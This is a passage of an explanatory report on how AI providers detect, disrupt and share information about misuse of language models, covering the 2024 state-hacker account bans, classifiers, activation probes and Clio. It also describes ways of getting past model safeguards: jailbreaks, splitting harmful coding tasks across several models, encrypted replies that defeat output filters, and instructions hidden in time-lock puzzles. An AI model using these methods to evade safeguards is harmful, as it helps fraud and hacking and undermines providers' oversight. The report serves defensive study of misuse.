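# Monitoring, information sharing and revised safeguards: how AI providers respond to misuse they cannot fully prevent

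## What is the layered response to AI misuse?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer the public large language models, programs that answer questions, write text and produce computer code on request. Most people use them for ordinary purposes, but some use them to run frauds, break into computers or spread propaganda. The layered response to AI misuse is the set of measures these companies take against such uses. They try to prevent misuse, watch for what they failed to prevent and cut it off, exchange what they learn with other developers, and revise their defences after each finding.

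Misuse here means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm, against the provider's rules. A provider is a company that runs a model on its own or rented computers and lets others use it. Users don't have a copy of the model, so all requests and replies pass through the provider's computers. The provider can therefore read them, link them to an account and close that account.

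Providers use several layers of safeguards, which are measures to stop, detect or limit misuse. First, developers train their models to refuse certain kinds of help. Some users get round this with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help it would normally refuse. Providers therefore add classifiers, programs that read a request, a reply or the model's internal activity and score how likely it is to be harmful. A high score can block the reply or flag the account for staff. Human investigators then review the account's activity over days or weeks and try to work out whether it belongs to a threat actor, a person or group that carries out harmful operations, such as a state hacking unit or a fraud ring. If it does, they can ban the account.

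Security engineers call the use of several safeguards together defence in depth. It helps because one safeguard may catch what another misses, so the benefit depends on the safeguards failing in different cases. For example, a ban based on the user's identity can stop someone whose requests all looked harmless.

### The disclosure of February 2024

The case that made this approach widely known roughly followed this pattern. On 14 February 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that it had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups with ties to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Its partner Microsoft published the technical detail the same day in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024).

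The work started from Microsoft's threat intelligence, which is its evidence about who threat actors are, how they work and how to recognise them. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 of them, including 160 state groups and 50 ransomware gangs, and knew many of the online identities and computer systems they used. It collected activity from those systems and passed it to OpenAI, which looked for misuse on its own service. The table shows what the two companies reported. Phishing, which appears in it more than once, means sending deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files.

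| Group | Who is behind it, according to Microsoft | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communication and radar imaging, possibly for the war in Ukraine; basic scripting, such as handling files |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding think tanks and experts on North Korea; drafting text probably for phishing; understanding publicly known software flaws; basic scripting |
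| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, probably the Revolutionary Guard Corps | Phishing emails, including one to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built; app and web code; ways for malware to escape detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | A group affiliated with the Chinese state | Research on companies and security tools; debugging and scripts; translation and text probably for phishing; commands of the sort an intruder uses after a break-in |
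| Salmon Typhoon | A group affiliated with the Chinese state | Translating technical papers; public information on intelligence agencies; fixing code errors; ways to hide processes on a computer |

Much of this would pass unnoticed in the traffic of any software company or university. Microsoft described one case in which the model refused to help Salmon Typhoon with code that looked malicious. The accounts seem to have been shut down mainly because Microsoft already knew whose they were. A group that nobody was tracking could have made the same requests with a much better chance of staying hidden.

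OpenAI judged that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond what attackers could already do with public tools that don't use AI. This agreed with earlier tests in which outside security experts had probed GPT-4, then its best model, for dangerous abilities. Microsoft had seen no particularly novel attack technique, and no significant attack that used the models it monitored closely. Both companies had an interest in concluding that the models had helped attackers little, and neither said how many accounts were involved. Their findings also cover only the groups they caught.

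That judgement was about early 2024, and later cases changed it. By November 2025 a rival provider, Anthropic, had described a spying operation that AI largely ran (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The security news site CyberScoop drew a broader lesson from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once held over lone criminals.

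OpenAI also cited the 2024 case in a debate over how to release models. In March 2024, a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, asked for views on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer. OpenAI (2024) replied that the five groups had used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and that it could not have disrupted them if those models had been widely available for download, since the hackers could have run them on their own hardware. This argument suits OpenAI's business, which sells access to models, but OpenAI is right on the narrow point that a developer cannot stop someone from using a downloaded model by closing their account.

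### Four commitments and an admission

In the statement, OpenAI committed to monitoring and disrupting malicious state-affiliated actors, working with the rest of the AI industry, improving its safeguards based on what it found, and reporting publicly.

Several teams of investigators monitor for misuse and disrupt it, using OpenAI's own models to follow up leads and analyse how adversaries behave on the service. Once they find an adversary, the company can disable its accounts, end a service or limit access to resources.

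OpenAI promised to exchange information about state-affiliated actors regularly. Microsoft's principles, announced the same day, were more specific. When Microsoft sees a threat actor using another company's AI, it will promptly notify that company and share relevant data, so that the company can verify the finding and act under its own rules. Such sharing matters because each provider may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of one operation, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Providers now exchange some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

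The promise to keep improving safeguards rests on OpenAI's expectation that what the most sophisticated groups try today may become common later. The activity of a few state hackers can therefore give early warning of what a much larger number of less skilled imitators may try.

OpenAI committed to public reporting "when warranted", which leaves the choice of cases to the company. In October 2024, its *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* reported that it had disrupted more than 20 operations since the start of that year. Two years later, the company was still publishing case studies such as *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. These reports show outsiders what OpenAI caught, but not what share of all misuse that represents, because nobody knows the total.

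Near the end of the 2024 statement, OpenAI conceded that it would "not be able to stop every instance" and said it aimed to make it harder for malicious actors to remain undetected. Success at this goal has to be judged differently from success at prevention, which fails with the first successful fraud. A provider that promises to make misuse slower, riskier and more expensive has to show how quickly it finds the people responsible and how hard it is for them to return. Providers settle for this more modest goal for reasons that include jailbreaks and the fact that honest and dishonest users can make the same request in the same words.

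Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides the company's response to misuse of its Claude models into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Leads come from the company's detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. In the attribution step, the company names whoever is behind an account only where the evidence allows.

### Where the approach came from

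OpenAI developed this approach over about five years, starting with GPT-2, a model it built in 2019 and gave away. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for disinformation or phishing emails. It therefore chose staged release, publishing a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the pauses gave time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

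When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, it reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no actual instances. It added that it could not be aware of all threats. Once published, GPT-2 ran on other people's computers, where OpenAI could not monitor its use. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the text the largest version produced, but considered it too inaccurate to rely on alone.

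OpenAI kept GPT-3, a far more capable successor, on its own machines. In June 2020 it opened an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model and receive its replies. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this: the API would bring in revenue, spare small firms the expense of running a very large model, and make misuse easier to deal with, since a published model is one "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". At this stage OpenAI relied mostly on vetting in advance. It admitted only approved customers and uses, and before an application went live its staff reviewed who the end users were, how freely they could generate text and what the developer planned to do about misuse.

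Vetting of that sort does not scale to millions of users. By March 2022 OpenAI had dropped its waiting list, saying it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse, and people in supported countries could sign up directly. GPT-3 had become a widely available model, one that almost anyone can use without being vetted. OpenAI now had to rely on detecting misuse after the fact for much of the protection that advance approval had provided.

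OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company learned from two years of watching for misuse. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, many of them for purposes it had not prepared for. It had expected political disinformation and malware, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and users who acted out racist fantasies with the model. It had capped the length of replies because past propaganda campaigns had relied on long misleading articles, but a pilot study found that such limits had little effect on violations of its rules. The company came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater danger. It also admitted that it had been slow to act on some misuse for which it had no clear policy. These findings are modest, but laboratory tests had not produced them, and they give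 providers a practical reason to revise safeguards after release. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (June 2022) recommends publishing such lessons.

### One fraud, layer by layer

A hypothetical ring of twenty people runs a fake investment firm from a rented office. It resembles several rings that OpenAI has described.

One member opens an account and asks the model for messages to trick pensioners into paying money into a nonexistent trading platform. The model refuses. He then asks it to translate a friendly greeting into Spanish and to write a short biography of a financial analyst. Both requests are dual-use, meaning they can serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and the model helps with both. Real scammers work much like this. In the cases in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), most of the scammers' exchanges with ChatGPT involved simple tasks such as translation.

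A week later a colleague pastes in a target's reply and asks for an answer that promises guaranteed returns, urges secrecy and demands a deposit before midnight. A classifier gives the exchange a high score and flags the account. The provider would be unwise to ban the account on that score alone, because people who receive such messages also paste in the same wording to ask whether they are genuine. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams.

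An investigator then opens the file and sees that the account has written in the voices of six different "experts" and that nine other accounts promote the same firm. The lead could also have come from outside the provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company began investigating a network in Cambodia after a tip from WhatsApp.

The provider bans all ten accounts together, since a single ban would warn the rest. It sends the firm's name, web addresses and telephone numbers to the messaging service, other AI providers and the police. Its engineers use the conversations to retrain the classifier, so that it flags the next ring with a similar script within days of the ring starting up. They also add checks that make it harder for the same people to sign up again.

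By then the ring has been at work for some weeks, and the provider may never find out how much harm it did. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI inferred from the scammers' own messages that they might have dealt with hundreds of targets and that some victims had apparently lost thousands of dollars, but it could not verify those losses or establish the total. The ring also still has its scripts and its list of names. Scammers whom OpenAI had banned very often tried to start again, with a few changes in behaviour, probably to avoid a second ban.

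## Why can misuse not be fully prevented?

When providers say they cannot prevent all misuse of a model, they mean they cannot do so while keeping it useful to the public. A provider could end all misuse by switching the model off, and could come close by restricting it to a short list of approved replies.

The claim that misuse cannot be fully prevented has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version is that no safeguard of a certain kind could prevent all misuse, whatever tradeoffs the provider accepted. Researchers have proved this for some kinds of filter, but the proofs depend heavily on the conditions they assume. The weaker version is that a provider could stop nearly all misuse, but only by refusing or inspecting so much honest work that few people would accept the result. Most of the case for tolerating some misuse rests on the weaker version.

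### The same words from attackers and defenders

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, give the example of a user who asks for "the most effective ways to hack this network". The user could be a criminal, or a security professional whom the network's owner has hired to find its weaknesses. A program that reads only the request must help both or refuse both, however capable it is, because the request doesn't show whether the owner gave permission.

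A filter that sees only the text of dual-use requests cannot sort them perfectly. A provider can also check the account's history, the user's identity or proof of the owner's permission. With that information the difficulty becomes practical, because users can lie about their purposes, and checking the purposes of hundreds of millions of people would be slow, expensive and intrusive.

The same difficulty affects spear phishing, or phishing tailored to one person. The message can look much like a marketing email, and Anderljung and Hazell expected blocking it to interfere noticeably with honest use. They also found filters on image requests crude. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, while indirect descriptions could still produce violent pictures. They thought such filters would probably raise many more false alarms than correct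 ones. Those examples date from 2023. Better classifiers would avoid some of the sillier refusals, but they still could not supply a fact the user has left out.

Anderljung and Hazell argue that nearly every measure that hinders misuse also hinders some legitimate use, and they call the resulting choice the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They judge a measure by multiplying two ratios.

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

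Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses the measure catches ÷ share of legitimate uses it wrongly catches) × (average effect on the misuses it catches ÷ average effect on the uses it catches)

The product is the harm a measure prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys, so the measure does more good than damage when the product is above 1. Suppose one in every 1,000 requests for an email is for phishing, and a filter blocks 80% of those requests and 2% of the honest ones. The targetedness ratio is 80 ÷ 2, or 40, so the filter does as much good as damage if a phishing email does about 25 times as much harm as an honest email does good. These numbers are invented, but they show why the value of a measure depends so heavily on the type of misuse. The harm from a spam email might well be less than 25 times the value of an honest one, while the harm from help with a biological weapon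 would exceed any plausible threshold.

Both the harm and the value in this formula include effects on third parties, which can be large. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would receive 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in filtering it, which would make email much less useful. Restrictions can also reduce the value to third parties, since a provider that shuts academics out for fear of misuse also loses people who might have found faults in its model.

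In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anderljung and Hazell sort safeguards by when they act. Some restrict what people can do with AI, some limit the harm once someone misuses it, and some respond afterwards, for example by prosecuting the offender. Early restrictions tend to be blunt. A rule that a model may never write about violence, for example, would also stop it from analysing a war novel. Later measures can take more facts into account, and Anderljung and Hazell prefer them where they work. They think restrictions on capabilities are most justified when the harm is especially serious, when other measures do little by themselves, or when a provider can aim the restriction narrowly.

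Providers have good reason to tolerate some misuse at first and catch it later, because an investigator who sees ten accounts promoting a nonexistent investment firm has much more evidence to work with than a filter that processes one request for a friendly greeting in Spanish.

A developer might instead try to remove the dangerous ability from the model, so that users' intentions no longer matter. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this ideal but technically elusive, and add that it may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. Programming is the clearest case. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that strong coding ability is highly valuable for legitimate work and also useful for attacking computers.

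### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Some misuse involves no harmful request. In decomposition, a user splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. No single output achieves the harmful goal, but the outputs can be combined in a way that does.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call requests of this kind mosaic prompts in *LLM Censorship*. One of their examples is a malicious program whose separate functions all have ordinary uses. They note that Isaac Asimov described the same loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, with several robots each performing an apparently innocent step in a poisoning.

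A filter that checks one reply at a time can classify every reply correctly and still let through a harmful task that has been split into harmless parts. It cannot fully prevent this unless it also blocks the harmless parts, which honest users need. A provider can do better by looking at everything an account has asked for, but the attacker can spread the parts over several accounts, which the provider must then link. If the attacker also uses several providers, each company may see only harmless parts even after linking all of the attacker's accounts on its own service.

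Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, formalised and tested misuse that combines several models. In their set-up, an attacker has a collection of models and a goal it cannot reach unaided. At each turn, the attacker uses all the earlier requests and replies to choose a model and write the next request. It succeeds if it obtains an output that meets the goal within a fixed number of turns.

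Jones and colleagues argue that many harmful tasks combine a difficult, innocent part with an easy, malicious part. An attacker can use a capable model that refuses harmful requests for the difficult part and a weaker model that rarely refuses for the rest. The researchers tested this on 100 programming problems, each paired with three security flaws, where the attacker wanted working code that contained a chosen flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, never succeeded by itself because it refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model from Meta, succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together, the two models succeeded in 43% of cases, and the stronger model never had to produce anything malicious.

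The researchers also had each model do both parts of the task by itself. This barely helped, so the gain came from combining models with different strengths. The gain was smaller for some pairs. For example, Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, succeeded 24% of the time without help and 50% with Claude 3 Opus. An AI model wrote the problems and GPT-4, also an AI model, graded the results, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the jump from 3% to 43% is too large for this to explain. All these models are now old, but success generally rose when the researchers replaced either model in a pair with a stronger one, which suggests that progress in AI has not removed the problem.

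Glukhov and colleagues point out that decomposition requires the user to know how the parts fit together, and that parts can be so small that they add nothing. For example, a model that supplies single letters of the alphabet has not helped anyone write a dangerous document. These constraints limit what an unskilled person can gain, but less than it first appears, because Jones and colleagues also had a weak model propose the innocent subtasks, and this worked on some tasks that people find hard to split up.

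### What the theorems about filters prove

Glukhov and colleagues also tried to show mathematically that filtering a model's outputs by their meaning cannot work. Their first result applies Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953. According to the theorem, if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, such as being malware, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Since models read and write programs, no filter can judge all of those programs correctly.

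Rice's theorem assumes idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it does not technically apply to real machines. It also rules out only a filter that never passes malware and never rejects safe software. A filter that rejected every program it could not prove safe would let no malware through, but it would also reject a great deal of safe software.

Their second result covers outputs of limited length, so it is closer to real conditions. It needs two assumptions:

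- The model can follow any instruction to transform its reply in a reversible way, for example by encrypting it.
- If a reply is forbidden, its transformed version is also forbidden whenever the recipient knows how to reverse the transformation.

For any harmless reply and any forbidden one, some reversible transformation turns the forbidden reply into the harmless one. A filter that checks only the harmless text cannot detect whether the user has the key to reverse the transformation, so it can't safely allow the reply. The same reasoning applies to every possible reply, so the filter must either forbid everything or allow everything.

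The proof is valid, but it relies on a demanding standard: a filter must block any text that could conceivably carry a hidden meaning. Real filters can allow ordinary prose and accept the risk that it hides something. They can also check the user's request, and a request for an encrypted reply is suspicious. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover a filter that sees both request and reply, but they argue that such a filter still faces decomposition and the problem of judging programs. Their analysis also leaves out methods that read a model's internal activity.

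In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) also consider filters on requests. A filter has to use much less computation than the model it protects, since otherwise the provider might as well use the filter as the model. They prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is a model and a source of harmful requests such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful requests from the innocent ones.

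The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which seals a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. In this version, the puzzle's maker multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, then chooses a number r and asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Anyone who doesn't know p and q has to start with r and square t times in sequence, and extra computers don't speed this up. The maker, who knows p and q, can instead find the remainder e when 2^t is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), and then compute r^e modulo n. If t is one billion and n has 2,048 binary digits, the solver needs a billion squarings and the maker only a few thousand multiplications.

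In the theorem, a harmful instruction is hidden in such a puzzle inside an innocent-looking request. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the request from an ordinary one. The model has enough time to solve it and then obeys the instruction.

Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that have more computing time than the model. Harmful requests can defeat even these filters if the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model has a public key and holds the matching secret. Another theorem describes a model whose harmful replies look the same as safe ones to any efficient output filter, including one that runs for longer than the model. A further theorem covers filters that rewrite requests instead of blocking them.

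The main theorem proves that there is a model that no fast outside filter can protect. It does not prove that every model is like this, or that any model now on sale is. The paper describes its model as contrived, since it searches its input for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. The paper also notes that security experts have dismissed contrived attacks before and regretted it, and cites a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that seemed artificial until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it does not provide an estimate of how often a real filter will fail. The theorems also apply only to filters that cannot see inside the model, so they leave open what a provider might achieve by monitoring its own model's internal activity.

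The 2025 results rely on assumptions from cryptography, and AI systems made progress in neighbouring fields in 2026. In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. The hypothesis held that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm is faster than that for large n but still far from efficient, and that it does not extend to all problems of similar difficulty.

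The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) does not invalidate the theorems about filters. Glukhov and colleagues use Rice's theorem and a counting argument, neither of which assumes that any problem takes a long time to solve. Ball and colleagues assume the existence of time-lock puzzles, public-key encryption or one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), none of which requires ETH. The new algorithm also has no practical effect on these tools. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm just tries all the possibilities on every input that fits in any computer's memory.

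Progress in codebreaking matters more here, because the puzzle described above is secure only if nobody can recover p and q from n. A filter that could recover them could use the maker's shortcut. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged an immediate move to newer encryption (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz traced the warning to unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not think anyone had cracked current encryption (Zvi, 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). Officials saw no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Cryptographers have built other puzzles on a different problem, called Learning With Errors, which they hope will also withstand quantum computers. If the puzzle described above failed, the main theorem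 would need a new construction, but its general lesson would probably survive.

### What happens when experts attack the safeguards

A November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. They used prompt injection, which the update describes as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. The figure comes from developers' own tests of major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rate had been falling, and newer models may resist these attacks better.

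If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a safeguard that stopped 93% of attempts would still let at least one of ten through about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures, but the calculation shows why a safeguard that stops most requests can still give poor protection against a patient person. An attacker who finds a method that works can also share it with others.

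Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, another GovAI summary, writes that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and that users found a jailbreak within 24 hours. The work did reduce rule-breaking replies by 82%. Developers have since made attacks harder by training models on examples of them. But Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still routinely devised new ones, and cited a public competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks.

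Companies with a great deal of money and a strong interest in success had not built a secure safeguard. This record is a better guide to the next few years than a theorem about a contrived model, though it does not prove that a secure safeguard is impossible.

Even if a company's testers fail to cause harm, an outsider might succeed by trying for longer. Shah and colleagues propose compensating for this by giving testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of the system that is easier to attack. They add that such tests can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to connect this difficulty to the overall risk.

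### Rare misuse among a billion users

A classifier that was right far more often than this would still have a problem with false alarms. When the base rate, the share of all users who are actually harmful, is very low, even a small error rate among honest users produces more false alarms than correct ones.

A hypothetical service has one billion users, of whom 10,000, or one in 100,000, misuse it. Its classifier catches 95% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest users (the false positive rate). The provider could instead set the classifier to require stronger evidence, so that it would catch 60% of misusers and wrongly flag 0.001% of honest users.

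| | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers it catches | 9,500 | 6,000 |
| Misusers it misses | 500 | 4,000 |
| Honest users it flags | about 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 0.9% | about 38% |

The share of flags that are correct is bt ÷ (bt + (1 − b)f), where b is the base rate of misuse, t is the share of misusers the classifier catches and f is the false positive rate. When b is one in 100,000, f must be extremely small for most flags to be correct. If misuse were a hundred times as common, nearly half of the same classifier's flags at the sensitive setting would be correct.

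The provider could not justify banning everyone the classifier flags at either setting. At the sensitive setting, it would ban more than 100 honest people for every misuser. At the stricter one, it would still ban more honest people than misusers, and it would miss 4,000 misusers. Human review would help, but at ten minutes per case it would take about 168,000 hours at the sensitive setting and about 2,700 at the stricter one.

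The choice between the settings depends on the harm at stake. Moving from the stricter setting to the sensitive one catches another 3,500 misusers but flags another 990,000 honest users, or about 283 honest users for each additional misuser. That is clearly too many to flag to stop someone sending spam, but well worth it to stop someone trying to start an epidemic if the only consequence for each honest user is one refused answer.

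The calculation therefore supports only the weaker claim that the drawbacks of full prevention are too great. It also treats the classifier's decision as final and each user as a single case, but providers can add further checks. Later sections examine how well real monitors perform.

### Where prevention might nearly succeed

The arguments so far apply most strongly to fraud, hacking and propaganda, where honest and harmful requests overlap and a single successful misuse does limited damage. They apply less to a few narrow dangers, such as detailed help with biological weapons. Few people have a legitimate need for such help, so a provider can refuse broadly without inconveniencing many customers, and can vet the specialists who do need it. The possible harm is also large enough to justify many unnecessary refusals.

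Some technical evidence supports this hope. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that removing dangerous material from a model's training data works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger safeguards on new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. For misuse that could cause severe harm, Shah and colleagues aim to block bad actors' access to the dangerous capability altogether by combining trained refusals, monitoring and vetted access with security against theft of the model.

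Even narrowly defined dangers overlap with legitimate science. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who in 2021 used a drug-discovery model to look for poisons. Within hours it had proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers offer such models only through their own computers, block results above a certain toxicity and let approved scientists apply for exceptions. But the researchers had built their model from public data and software, so someone else could build another. The molecules also have to be made before they can harm anyone, and Anderljung and Hazell think that controls on chemicals and on the companies that synthesise them probably matter more than controls on the AI.

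A provider can also decide not to release a model. Clifford argues that if a single act of misuse could be catastrophic, it may be irresponsible to release a model until safeguards become more reliable. Unless someone steals the model, withholding it prevents all public misuse, but it also prevents all legitimate public use. Clifford thought the benefits of GPT-4-era models probably outweighed the harms, partly because the models made too many mistakes to be very dangerous. He added that some safeguards might not even have been worth the trouble they caused users. That reassurance is weaker for more capable models, but the public also loses more benefits when those models are withheld.

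## How do providers detect misuse?

Providers look for misuse in several places because no single place provides enough evidence. Automatic checks that use few resources cover most or all traffic, and slower checks that use more cover the small part that the first checks flag. The table gives the usual order, with rough timings.

| Stage | What it sees | How soon it acts | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
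| Classifiers on requests and replies | The current exchange, sometimes with earlier messages | Within seconds, often before the user sees the reply | A blocked reply, a switch to a weaker model, a flag on the account |
| Probes | The model's internal activity | While the model is writing | A blocked reply, or a closer check by a slower classifier |
| Review of stored traffic | Many past conversations | Hours to weeks later | New leads, corrections to the classifiers |
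| Account signals | Past flags, sign-up details, payments, links to other accounts | Minutes to weeks | Stricter limits, closer monitoring, suspension |
| Human investigators | Flagged conversations and evidence from outside | Days to weeks | Bans on whole networks, a report to the police |
| Tips from outside | Harm or identities that the provider can't see | Whenever someone notices | A new investigation |

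Providers usually respond more severely as the danger grows. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members may block or change a reply, end a session, send the case to staff or, in severe cases, go to the police. SC Media reported that OpenAI may also route a suspicious request to a safer or less capable model. If the suspicion is wrong, this does less harm than a refusal because the user still gets an answer.

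### Checks while the model answers

The simplest classifier is an ordinary language model instructed to label an exchange as harmful or not. Staff can change what it flags by rewriting the instruction. But the provider has to run a second model on every exchange it checks, which adds expense and delay. A smaller model reduces both, usually with some loss of accuracy.

Providers can also train a model specifically to detect misuse. Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Google's ShieldGemma are such classifiers, and anyone can download them. Anthropic trains what it calls constitutional classifiers on large numbers of harmful and harmless examples, which a language model generates from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. The harmless examples matter because a classifier trained only on questions about nerve agents might also flag a student's question about pesticides. These classifiers can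 score a reply while the model is still writing it and stop it partway through. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to find a jailbreak that worked on many different requests.

A probe is cheaper still. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent its intermediate work. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

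Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + c))

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations, and engineers find the weights w₁, w₂ and so on and the constant c by training the probe on harmful and harmless examples. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe may also detect harmful activity when the text looks innocent.

The probe gives a score for each token, a word or piece of a word, and engineers have to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose a reply has 2,000 tokens, of which 20 form a dangerous passage. If those 20 score 0.9 and the others 0.05, the average is only about 0.06, and the passage goes undetected. Using the highest score would catch it, but a harmless reply could then be flagged because of a single high-scoring token. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of misuse, and engineers generally have to retrain them for each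 new model.

OpenAI now uses activation classifiers, which work on the same principle. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added them to GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse, alongside trained refusals, other classifiers and later review of traffic.

### What a second check adds

A provider can run a check that takes little compute on everything and a more accurate one on whatever the first flags. In the earlier example of a service with one billion users, the sensitive classifier flagged 9,500 of the 10,000 misusers and about one million honest users. If a second check keeps 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones, about 9,000 misusers and 10,000 honest users remain flagged.

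- Misusers still flagged: 9,500 × 0.95, or about 9,000
- Honest users still flagged: 1,000,000 × 0.01, or about 10,000

After the second check, about 47% of the remaining flags are correct, up from 0.9%. At ten minutes per case, human review would take about 3,200 hours instead of 168,000. The stricter single classifier also flagged about 10,000 honest users, but it caught only 6,000 misusers, about 3,000 fewer.

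This calculation assumes the two checks make their mistakes independently. If engineers measured the 1% on ordinary traffic, it may not hold for the people the first classifier flags, an unusual group that includes security professionals, crime novelists and fraud victims who have pasted in the scammer's messages. A second classifier that reads the same words may well make the same mistakes. If it kept 20% of the false flags, reviewers would face 200,000 honest users alongside the 9,000 misusers, and only about 4% of the flags would be correct.

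A provider can avoid assuming that two checks are independent by measuring how accurate the second is on cases the first has flagged. It can also make the checks more independent by giving the second one different evidence. For example, a classifier might score the text, while the second check looks at whether the account was created minutes after another account was banned on the same computer.

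### Stored traffic and private summaries

Providers detect some misuse only later, when they compare many conversations or learn what to look for. Staff can search stored records for a newly discovered scam script and find out what the classifiers missed. How far back they can look depends on how long the company keeps its records. In 2025, OpenAI kept requests and replies from its API for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and Google kept those from its Gemini API for 55 days. Anthropic kept conversations it had flagged as breaking its rules for up to two years.

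Staff could not read all this traffic, and most users would not want them to. In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a method for summarising conversations in bulk without showing them to staff. It works in four steps:

- A language model writes short notes on each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other identifying details.
- A program turns the notes into lists of numbers, so that similar notes get similar numbers, and groups those that lie close together.
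- A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details, and the system discards groups that are too small.
- The system arranges the groups under broader headings, which staff can browse.

Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. On real traffic, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam meant to raise websites in search results. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Clio also helped staff find mistakes in the classifiers, such as flagging job seekers' harmless requests for help with their CVs.

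Clio is much better at detecting mass abuse than lone attackers. It discards small groups to protect privacy, but this also hides one person doing something rare. Privacy is weaker in safety work, because Anthropic let a small number of authorised staff trace suspicious groups back to accounts. The company needs this access to ban anyone, so such summaries reduce how much staff read but don't make users anonymous.

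### From one account to a network

A single flag is weak evidence, but evidence about an account accumulates. The calculation is simplest in odds, the number of misusers for each honest user:

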